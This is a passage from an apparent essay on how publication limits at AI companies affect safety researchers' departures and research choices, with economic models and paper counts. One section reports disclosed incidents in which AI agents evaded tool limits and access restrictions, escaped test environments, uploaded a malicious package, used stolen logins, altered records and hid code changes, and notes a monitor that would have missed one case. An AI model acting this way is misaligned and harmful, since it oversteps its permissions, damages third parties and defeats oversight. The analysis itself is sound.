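| Do a year of secret work, then leave | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Do a year of work she can publish, then leave for $450,000 | $850,000 | $850,000 |

If the company allowed publishing, she would stay for a year and then leave, however well known she was at the start. A ban removes that choice. If she is well known, she leaves at once, a year earlier. If she is little known, she stays for both years, and the company pays $400,000 to keep someone who could have earned $450,000 elsewhere. The dividing line between the two cases is a first-year offer of $350,000.

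The same ban therefore increases departures in the first year and reduces them in the second. It pushes out researchers who have a reputation to lose and keeps those who have not yet built one. A company that looked only at the second year might conclude that secrecy helped retention.

A researcher may also want to publish for its own sake. If she values this at $20,000 a year, leaving at once is worth $40,000 more to her over the two years, and the dividing line drops to $310,000. She then leaves even if she is little known. Stern's biologists appeared to give up a larger share of their pay than this for permission to publish. If references from former colleagues raised her second-year offer above $400,000, she could also do a year of secret work and still gain by moving.

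The company could keep the well-known researcher by promising to pay her more than $440,000 in the second year. But once she has done a year of secret work, her best alternative pays $300,000, so the company could keep her for less than it promised. She therefore has good reason to get the promise in writing.

### What departing researchers have said

When the *Financial Times* reported on Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules in 2025, a former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer". According to ITdaily, some people left directly because of the restrictions. This is the clearest claim that secrecy has pushed researchers out of an AI company, but it comes from anonymous sources, doesn't include the number of departures and concerns DeepMind's researchers in general. The remark about careers could also support the opposite prediction, that secrecy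 keeps researchers from leaving, because a researcher whose career has suffered that badly will have trouble finding another job.

Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing its "transformer" paper, the 2017 work behind today's language models. That paper made its authors famous, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Someone who made an equally important discovery at DeepMind today might have more reason to leave than he did, but far fewer people outside the company would know to recruit them.

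Nicholas Carlini resembles the well-known researcher in the example because he had a strong public record when he left Google over paper approvals. But he did not complain of losing credit. He wrote that research on security flaws should be open by default because the field has much to learn in little time. He also thought papers should be written for scientists, without publicity or a lawyer's hedging, so he would still have been bothered by a review that approved every paper but rewrote the awkward parts. He acknowledged that being able to leave an otherwise excellent job over something like this was a privilege.

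Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then advised its leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the publishing constraints had "become too much" for him. He said OpenAI was now so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He had not always agreed with the company's position on publication review, but he thought it "reasonable for there to be some publishing constraints in industry" and had helped write several versions of the rules.

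Brundage also wanted to be, and to seem, less biased than an AI company employee, and he had already given OpenAI's leaders much of his advice. He said it was hard to rank these reasons. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that changes at the company might have finally prompted him to leave. OpenAI had hired senior policy staff who took over parts of his work, and his economic research team was about to move under the new chief economist. Brundage had not responded to Meyer's questions.

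His case is good evidence that publication limits can contribute to a resignation, since he said they did and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. He left on friendly terms and advised most people to accept a job at OpenAI if they could get one, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next project. But he worked mainly on policy. He thought some policy research was better done outside a company, and that this was probably less often true of safety and security work.

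Tom Cunningham's reasons for leaving OpenAI are harder to check. He was an economist on the team that studied how AI affects work and the economy. eWeek, relaying a report in *WIRED*, says he left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he reportedly wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left in recent months.

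Cunningham's CV confirms the move, listing him in economic research at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025 and then at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates their risks. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, so the company had not stopped the team from publishing altogether. His motive is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources and the leaked message. An OpenAI spokesman denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, because it builds the technology it studies, must also take responsibility for the outcomes. Under that approach, a researcher could feel that his employer is softening his conclusions while the employer feels it is being responsible.

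### Zeki Data's figures

Individual accounts cannot show how often researchers leave over publishing. The broadest recent figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In August 2026 it used public information to analyse 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. These included research scientists, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff or people in non-technical jobs.

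Nolan reported that DeepMind had about 12 arrivals for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research.

The ratio depends on both hiring and departures, so it can fall even if no more people leave than before. If a company's arrivals drop from 1,200 to 200 while its departures stay at 100, its ratio falls from 12:1 to 2:1. For the same reason, a fast-growing company almost always has a high ratio. The last column of the table gives the ratio each company would have if it grew at the rate Zeki reported and a tenth of its staff left every year.

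| Company | Arrivals per departure | Period | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Ratio if 10% left every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 3.7 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not reported | – |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% | 10.7 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% | 16.2 |

This calculation is rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods. Still, Anthropic would have more than four times DeepMind's ratio even if staff at both companies were equally likely to leave, so much of the actual gap may reflect how fast Anthropic is hiring. Zeki's ratios for the rivals are also from 2025, while DeepMind's is from the summer of 2026, after a bad few months for the company.

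The timing does not clearly tie the fall to the publication rules either, since Carlini says they had been tightening for years before the *Financial Times* report. The starting and finishing figures alone cannot show whether the ratio fell before or after any particular change. The starting quarter was also unusual, because Google merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind that April. If Zeki counted any of Brain's staff as arrivals, the starting ratio was artificially high.

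DeepMind also changed in other ways between 2023 and 2026. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. They did not list publishing among the reasons. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly expected to build products for Google. Fortune (2026) reported stalled models, missed deadlines and burnt-out staff at DeepMind, as well as a reorganisation that employees said shifted power back to Google's headquarters in California. DeepMind may have restricted papers because it was turning into a product company, and people may have left for the same reason. Restrictions and departures would then increase together even if neither caused the other.

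The leavers' destinations do not show whether publication limits pushed them out either. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic's relative openness about safety research might have attracted some of them, but researchers have complained about publication limits at OpenAI as well. Nolan does not say how many of the other 40% went to universities or non-profits, where a researcher who mainly wanted to publish might be expected to go.

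The mix of specialists joining and leaving DeepMind fits the complaint about publishing better. DeepMind's embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI, and the company was losing expertise in roughly that area. Specialists in large language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Meanwhile, DeepMind was gaining people in robotics and in machine learning for science. However, rivals are also most eager to hire language-model specialists, and DeepMind was deliberately expanding in robotics.

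Departures from DeepMind also support Milgrom and Oster's theory. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 named authors, and 13 have left the company. One of them, John Jumper, won a share of a Nobel Prize for the work and moved to Anthropic in June 2026. These researchers had more public credit than almost anyone in the field, and rivals already knew what they had done. But the paper is five years old, so some of its authors would have moved on anyway, and DeepMind had recently reassigned most of them to other projects.

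Zeki did not separate safety researchers from other employees, and they are probably a small minority at companies of this size. It also relies on public information, so it is more likely to miss researchers who work in secret and keep their jobs off the internet. If secrecy keeps these researchers from leaving, Zeki's figures are a poor way to detect it.

### Other reasons for leaving

An older count does concern safety staff. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products. His explanation has more to do with whether the company would act on safety research than with whether it would publish it.

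Some researchers left because they could no longer choose what to study. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* describes the departure of Jerry Tworek, who thought OpenAI's focus on commercial measures such as user growth left no room for risky fundamental research. A former DeepMind scientist told Sifted that they left partly because they doubted fundamental projects would survive the push for products. More generous publication rules would not have helped either of them much. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is by a former employee who had tried to stop Google from signing a military AI deal, and who would have had the same objection at a company that published everything.

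Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could kill everyone. He thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026), so he was not on the safety staff. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners (*Scoop*, 2026).

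Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He stood to make money by staying quiet. He didn't need a paper to say what he wanted to say, since his resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, a larger audience than any safety paper is likely to get.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is a different case because they did not choose to leave. In October 2026 the company said it had removed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. ABC News published the Associated Press account of the dispute as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI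 had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

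Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell which is right. On either account, the dispute concerned what staff could share outside the company, but nobody has suggested that the three were trying to publish more. The firings could still make it harder for the remaining safety researchers to leave. If they become nervous about talking to evaluators and to colleagues at other companies, fewer outsiders will be able to vouch for them.

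### Wanting credit and wanting to warn people

A researcher may object to secrecy because it hides her achievement or because it hides a danger. Suppose a company has blocked her paper on a failing safeguard and offers either to publish the whole paper without her name or to keep it secret but let any employer she applies to read it in confidence. She should choose anonymous publication if she mainly wants to warn people, and the confidential reading if she is worried about her career.

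The former DeepMind researcher who spoke of a career killer would presumably choose the confidential reading. Carlini's argument was about what the field needs to know, and Cunningham's reported message was about the honesty of his team's research, so anonymous publication would have met more of their objections. Neither option quite suits Brundage, who wanted to persuade policymakers that AI was advancing quickly and had noticed that people dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from industry. He needed his name on the work to show that it came from an independent expert, not to help him get a job.

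None of the named researchers says he left because secrecy kept him from getting credit. This may partly reflect what people are willing to say in public. Resigning over open science sounds better than resigning over a short publication list, and someone who left to rescue her career has little reason to write an essay about it. The one person who spoke bluntly about careers did so anonymously. Even so, the public cases suggest much more strongly that researchers leave when they cannot say what they think is important than that they leave to protect their reputations.

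### A study that could separate the causes

Dato and colleagues ran their study in a laboratory because real workplaces rarely allow a clean comparison. A worker's visibility depends on the firm, its jobs and the people it hires, and all of these also affect who leaves. A convincing study of safety researchers would need some of them to lose, by luck, the chance to publish.

Publication review might provide that luck. Some reviewers are stricter than others, and if a company gives each paper to whichever reviewer is free, some authors will draw a strict one by chance. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* similarly compared workers whose exposure to hoarding differed almost at random. An economist with access to company records could compare safety researchers who drew strict reviewers with those who drew lenient ones over three years. She would record who left, when they left and where they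 went, along with all job offers, including those they turned down. If a stale public record drives people out, authors with strict reviewers should leave sooner. If being less visible keeps them from leaving, authors with strict reviewers should receive fewer and lower offers, and those who stay past the first year should be less likely to leave afterwards.

Finding enough researchers for the study would be difficult. Suppose that 15% of researchers normally leave within a year and that a blocked paper raises this to 25%. If strict reviewers blocked every paper and lenient ones blocked none, the study would need about 250 researchers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In reality, strict reviewers might block only 20 more papers in every hundred than lenient ones. The difference in departures between the groups would then be 2 percentage points instead of 10,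 and the study would need more than 5,000 researchers in each. No company has nearly that many safety researchers. Several companies would have to pool their records for years, or the study would have to include other AI researchers and assume that safety staff behave the same way.

A cheaper design could use DeepMind's embargo, which applied to only some kinds of research. The economist could check whether departures rose more among DeepMind's generative AI researchers than among its robotics researchers after the rules changed, and whether the same gap opened at companies whose rules stayed the same. The comparison with other companies would account for industry-wide demand for language-model specialists, but not for other changes that affected only DeepMind's generative AI staff, such as pressure to improve Gemini. She would therefore also need to interview people after they left. She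 could offer them the choice between anonymous publication and a confidential reading, and ask what pay rise would have kept them under the old rules and under the new ones.

The companies would have to agree before the study began that she could publish whatever she found.

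## Whether it favours safety results that are easy to publicise

A safety researcher who stays at an AI company can usually publish some of her work but not all of it. Because published work earns public credit, she may spend a month on a striking demonstration when a dull internal safeguard would have protected more people. This preference for publishable tasks over more useful internal ones is called effort bias.

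Her company can also distort what outsiders read. Release bias means that a company approves some kinds of finding for publication more readily than others. Visibility bias means that the public record misrepresents the work done because the company never releases part of it. Release bias leads to visibility bias, which can also arise in other ways, for example when engineers build good safeguards and never write them up.

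All three biases can produce the same imbalance in the published literature. For example, a company's safety staff might publish 30 papers on attacking AI models and 10 on defending them.

| What happened | Projects finished (attack, defence) | Papers sent to review (attack, defence) | Papers published (attack, defence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort bias: staff preferred attacks because they earn more credit | 30, 10 | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
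| Release bias: reviewers stopped most of the defence papers | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 10 |
| Visibility bias without release bias: staff never wrote up most of the defences | 30, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |

Under effort bias, 20 defences that might have protected people don't exist. In the other two cases they exist and may already be protecting the company's customers, but other companies can't learn from them. Someone who counts papers sees 30 and 10 in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, she would need the company's list of finished projects and its record of what staff sent to review. Even the first case is a bias only if the missing defences would have done more good than the attack papers that staff wrote instead.

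### How public credit moves effort

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which some tasks are easier to reward than others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure. For a researcher, publishable work is the task that outsiders can reward.

A simplified version of their model shows how this works. The researcher puts effort *e*₁ into publishable work and *e*₂ into internal work, and earns a reward of *a*₁ or *a*₂ for each unit. She chooses the two efforts to maximise

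*a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ − ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) − *g* *e*₁*e*₂.

The first two terms are her rewards. The squared terms are the strain of working, which grows faster than her effort. In the last term, *g* measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other. They don't interfere if *g* is 0, and they compete for almost the same time and energy if it is close to 1.

She should increase each effort until a little more of it would cost her as much as it earned. This gives two equations:

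*a*₁ = *e*₁ + *g* *e*₂

*a*₂ = *e*₂ + *g* *e*₁

The first can be rearranged as *e*₁ = *a*₁ − *g* *e*₂. Putting this into the second gives

*e*₂ = (*a*₂ − *g* *a*₁) / (1 − *g*²),

and the same steps in the other order give

*e*₁ = (*a*₁ − *g* *a*₂) / (1 − *g*²).

The reward for publishable work, *a*₁, has a minus sign in the formula for internal effort, so raising it reduces internal work even if *a*₂ stays the same. In the following table, *g* is 0.5, the company rewards both tasks at 1, and public credit adds 0.5 to the reward for publishable work.

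| What the company lets her publish | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Effort on the first task | Effort on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only the first | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

When she may publish only the first task, she doubles her effort on it and halves her effort on the other. Her manager values the internal work as much as before, but each hour she spends on it is now an hour she could have used to earn more from the first task. If public credit were worth 1 instead of 0.5, she would do no internal work.

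Partial secrecy causes the distortion. A company that published nothing would have no effort bias, although its staff would do less of both tasks than if they could publish everything. The leading AI companies publish some safety work and hold back the rest, so they fall in the middle row.

A shift of effort may still be good for safety. In the example, public credit adds 0.67 units of publishable work and removes 0.33 units of internal work, so safety suffers only if a unit of internal work is more than twice as useful as a unit of publishable work. As long as she does some of each, this threshold is 1/*g*, which would be 5 if *g* were 0.2 and 1.25 if *g* were 0.8. If publishing made her better at internal work, *g* would be negative and public credit would increase both.

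In the model, she chooses her own tasks, whereas many managers would tell her to finish the safeguard. Her reward is proportional to her effort, with no luck involved, and the same simple formula describes how burdensome each task is. The reward for internal work, *a*₂, is fixed, although a company that noticed the drift could raise it. Holmström and Milgrom analysed a fuller version, in which the employer sees effort imperfectly and the worker dislikes risk, and concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward only what it can measure. An AI company can't fully adopt that remedy, because other people give out the public credit.

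The public reward also depends on how carefully reviewers read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Holmström and Milgrom and extends the worry to peer review. In its model, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements based on surface signs of quality. An author's gain from seeking acceptance rather than exploring is *α* + *βy*, where *y* is the share of reviewing that is quick. If *α* is −0.2 and *β* is 0.5, exploration rewards authors more until quick reviewing passes 40%. More acceptance-seeking papers can then overload reviewers and give them more reason to hurry, so a field can get stuck with both acceptance-seeking papers and quick reviews.

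Liu and colleagues present this as a warning and not a forecast, and their numerical inputs are illustrative. But if they are right, public credit may draw safety researchers towards papers that only look complete, regardless of what their employers keep secret.

### Attack papers and defence papers

AI security is a reasonable place to look for a bias towards results that are easy to publicise, because its papers divide fairly naturally into attacks and defences. Attack papers demonstrate ways to make an AI system fail or leak information, and defence papers offer ways to prevent this. Defences are often less exciting to read about, and companies have more reason to keep them private.

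Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified by hand the works cited in 16 review papers, most of which came from leading security conferences. Zhang classified a paper that contained both an attack and a defence by its main contribution, and left out papers that were mainly neither. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

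| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues (the remainder) | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

The imbalance varies widely between conferences. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, had 3.5 attacks per defence, while two of the largest AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had 0.82 and 0.84. But ECCV, an AI conference on computer vision, had 17. Zhang thinks the differences reflect what each research community likes to publish as well as the subject itself. The third row fits this, since attacks and defences are almost equal in number where security reviewers have the least influence. The near-equal numbers could also mean that reviewers reject defence papers more often, so more of them remain preprints.

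Zhang offers several explanations. An author can publish an attack by showing that one system fails once, and each new AI model provides a new target. A defence has to survive many kinds of attack, including ones designed to beat it, without making the system slower or less useful. Later work may also break it, so readers tend to see defences as temporary and attacks as lasting discoveries. Attacks are also often cheaper than defences. A university group can sometimes extract a neural network from a chip by measuring physical signals with fairly ordinary lab equipment, but preventing this may require the manufacturer to redesign the chip.

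These explanations describe effort bias, or at least the incentives for it. Zhang's remaining explanation concerns visibility, since companies want to protect their models but have little reason to describe the protections. One of the 16 reviews, on stealing models from devices such as phones, reported that its authors knew of no industry defences against several kinds of theft. Such defences may still exist, in which case part of the apparent shortage of defence work is a shortage of papers about it.

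Zhang considers two main objections. The first is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for some topics but points out that others have had years of attack research. The gap in the cited papers also widened between 2017 and 2022, when one might have expected it to shrink. The second objection is that the field has enough ideas for defences but lacks engineers to put them into products. Zhang partly agrees, but replies that private engineering gives the field no shared knowledge of what works.

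The 1.24 figure depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. One review, of attacks on models whose workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematically guaranteed defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out the first review lowers this ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the second raises it to 1.92. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in both cases, but the size of the lead means little.

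Across the 15 other surveys for which Zhang gives a ratio of attack papers to defence papers, the average is 2.15. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites four attacks per defence and another cites four defences per attack, their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average to 2.1 even though the two imbalances are equal and opposite. The median of the 15 ratios is 1.81, and pooling all the surveys' papers gives 1.68. The average also omits a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data), for which Zhang lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers.

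All these counts cover work that literature reviewers chose to cite, which may differ from what researchers produced. Papers since 2022 are underrepresented because reviews take time to write. Zhang also warns that the sample may miss much of AI safety, including alignment. It doesn't separate university researchers, who can normally publish whatever they finish, from company staff, who can't. The paper is decent evidence that security venues reward attacks more than defences, but it provides little evidence of how safety researchers at AI companies spend their time.

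### The topics companies publish on

Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used an AI model to sort the safety papers into eight topics based on their titles and abstracts. They divided papers from several institutions among those institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

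The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Universities paid much more attention to ethics and bias. Both published few papers about what happens after a model is released. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies depend heavily on both. The companies must know a good deal about filters that they have not published, so this gap is probably visibility bias. They have an obvious security reason for withholding some of that knowledge.

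Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". Such words appeared in about 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the next table converts the counts into rates.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
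|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive features and reward hacking | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies published at twice the universities' rate on accuracy, which includes hallucinations, where a model makes things up. One would expect few such papers if companies simply hid embarrassing subjects. They may publish them because customers complain about errors and fixing them sells products, but the subject is still unflattering. Companies lag behind universities most clearly in medicine and misinformation, though they published only eight or nine papers on each, so a handful more would change the comparison.

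Neither group published anything on addiction to AI systems or on people forming relationships with them. University researchers don't need an AI company's permission to write about these topics, so release bias can't be the whole explanation. But they need data, and only the companies have full records of how people use their products. The companies' secrecy about these records may hold back university research even when nobody blocks a paper.

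*Brainrot* (2026) found a similar gap in a wider set of papers. It searched the proceedings of AI research venues for keywords and found that the number of safety papers had grown from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. The main topics were information hazards, such as a model revealing private data, and discrimination and hate speech. The paper argues that researchers have overlooked addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI.

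Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics both to commercial incentives and to the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone has good reason to study alignment rather than marketing, with or without public credit. That choice might be mistaken, but it would not be effort bias. Counting papers doesn't show whether a researcher chose alignment for this reason or because alignment papers are widely read.

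Ease of publication also does not explain every change in what safety researchers study. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links this change to the spread of chatbots, which people urgently needed to attack and protect. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, although such work reveals few trade secrets and gives attackers little help, so a company should have no trouble releasing it. The 2020 shares may rest on very few papers, since 19 and 6 out of 34 would give exactly 55.9% and 17.6%.

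### When review stops the striking result

Publication review can also work against results that are easy to publicise. The papers that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked, on Gemini's weak performance and on flaws in ChatGPT, would have attracted plenty of attention.

A researcher who expects her company to block unflattering papers may stop writing them. For example, a paper on a serious flaw in the company's model might bring her 1 unit of public credit if published but have only a 30% chance of approval, so its expected credit is 0.3. A routine paper on a training method might bring only 0.4 units but have a 90% chance of approval, so its expected credit is 0.36 and she writes that one instead. Release bias then affects what she works on as well as what gets published. If everyone at the company reasons like this, hardly anyone will submit an unflattering paper, and the company's records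 will show that reviewers hardly ever block one.

However, AI companies do publish unflattering results, and Anthropic published several in the autumn of 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude, Anthropic's family of models, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

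A month earlier Anthropic had published a longer account of four more serious incidents. During cybersecurity tests, an outside partner's faulty set-up had connected Claude models to the real internet, although the models had been told they had no access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor would have concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

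Anthropic has also published case studies in which AI agents alter records, hide a code change, or coach a person acting on their behalf. The company wants developers to have concrete examples to test for. Publishing them is evidence against a bias towards flattering results, but not against a bias towards striking ones, because newspapers like this kind of story.

Less dramatic admissions are better evidence that review does not simply select for publicity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This technical post, which few customers will read, casts doubt on one of the company's main safety methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes what each of the company's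 measurement methods can reveal and where each falls short. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is a public adaptation of a document written for Anthropic's staff about a month earlier. evhub thought current models were mostly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

These publications do not rule out release bias, because outsiders can see which unflattering findings a company published but not how many it held back. Some of the autumn disclosures would also have been hard to avoid, since Anthropic had notified the organisations that Claude had affected and any of them could have gone to the press. Candour can also help a company's reputation. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gave the size of the company's search. Anthropic also cited the incidents as one reason it supports a coordinated approach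 to the pace of AI development, so the incidents fitted a position it already held.

The evidence shows that AI companies release some bad news. They may still be selective, for example by publishing misbehaviour by models more readily than weaknesses in the safeguards that customers rely on. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it reports about model behaviour and when. If it publishes them, outsiders will at least be able to ask whether a missing finding met them.

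Recent changes at two interpretability teams also fit poorly with the theory of effort bias. Lindsey says Anthropic's team used to concentrate on a long-term programme to understand neural networks completely, but has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now tries to detect misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and to find the causes of incidents. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team described a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

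Both teams had published a good deal under their older programmes and could presumably have continued. Their change of course suggests that usefulness influences what safety researchers do, even if public credit does too. But the new work may be just as easy to publicise. Lindsey's team helped investigate the cybersecurity incidents, and the investigations both served the company's needs and led to widely read reports. In projects of that kind, *e*₁ and *e*₂, which the model treats as separate efforts, are largely the same effort.

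### Criticism and reuse

Directing effort towards results that are easy to publicise is a problem only if those results are less useful than the internal work they displace. Publication can make a result more useful, because outsiders can find its mistakes and other companies can apply it.

Computer security has dealt with this the longest. Its experts use "security by obscurity" as an insult for systems that rely on nobody knowing how they work. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured everything except the key. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it a little harder to attack. But the system's owners are tempted to rely on secrecy, which also keeps away the people who would have found the flaws.

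The same history gives a partial defence of attack papers. A hidden flaw is still there, and somebody malicious may find it. Publishing an attack pushes the owner to repair the system and teaches other designers what to avoid. Hall and colleagues add that security researchers expect a good attack paper to offer further insight or a remedy, and expect its authors to warn the owner first. Such a paper is partly defence work, though a count like Zhang's might include it only as an attack.

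AI companies may get less from this arrangement than software companies do. A software company can often fix a reported flaw with an update, but an AI company may not be able to. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause, although it had the model, the training data and a strong motive. If nobody can fix a weakness, publishing it may help attackers for longer than it helps anyone else.

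Outside scrutiny did, however, improve Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July 2026 the company described three incidents and said they were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real internet was part of a simulation. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident among them. By September the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. In later experiments, clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous.

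Anthropic's own staff made these corrections, but they found the missing transcripts because an outsider was going to look at them, so the company might not have reached the same conclusions in private. The company also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so a researcher elsewhere can now disagree with its revised explanation.

Open publication does not guarantee good work. According to one of the reviews that Zhang collected, many papers on extracting training data from language models, or on detecting what was in it, claim strong results from weak tests. In other studies, attackers succeed mainly under conditions that favour them. Such papers can make a threat look worse than it is and lead defenders to work on the wrong problem. But another review in the collection showed that some of these threats were weaker than earlier papers had suggested, which was possible because those papers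 were public. An exaggerated internal report may never reach a critic with the time or motive to refute it.

Other researchers also use what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Some of this is probably the Matthew effect, and citations don't show that anybody became safer. Still, other developers have copied the most cited alignment methods into their own models, so it is hard to believe that those methods were a poor use of time just because they were easy to publicise.

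In the earlier example, public credit did harm only if a unit of internal work was more than twice as useful as a unit of publishable work. Reuse raises that threshold. If three companies can use the published result equally well and only one can use the internal result, the internal work has to be more than six times as useful to that company as the published result is to each of the three. A safeguard that closes a dangerous gap the week before a release might easily be six times as useful as the fifth paper showing that chatbots can be tricked, but it is much less likely to be six times as useful as the first such paper.

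## Ways to give credit without publishing

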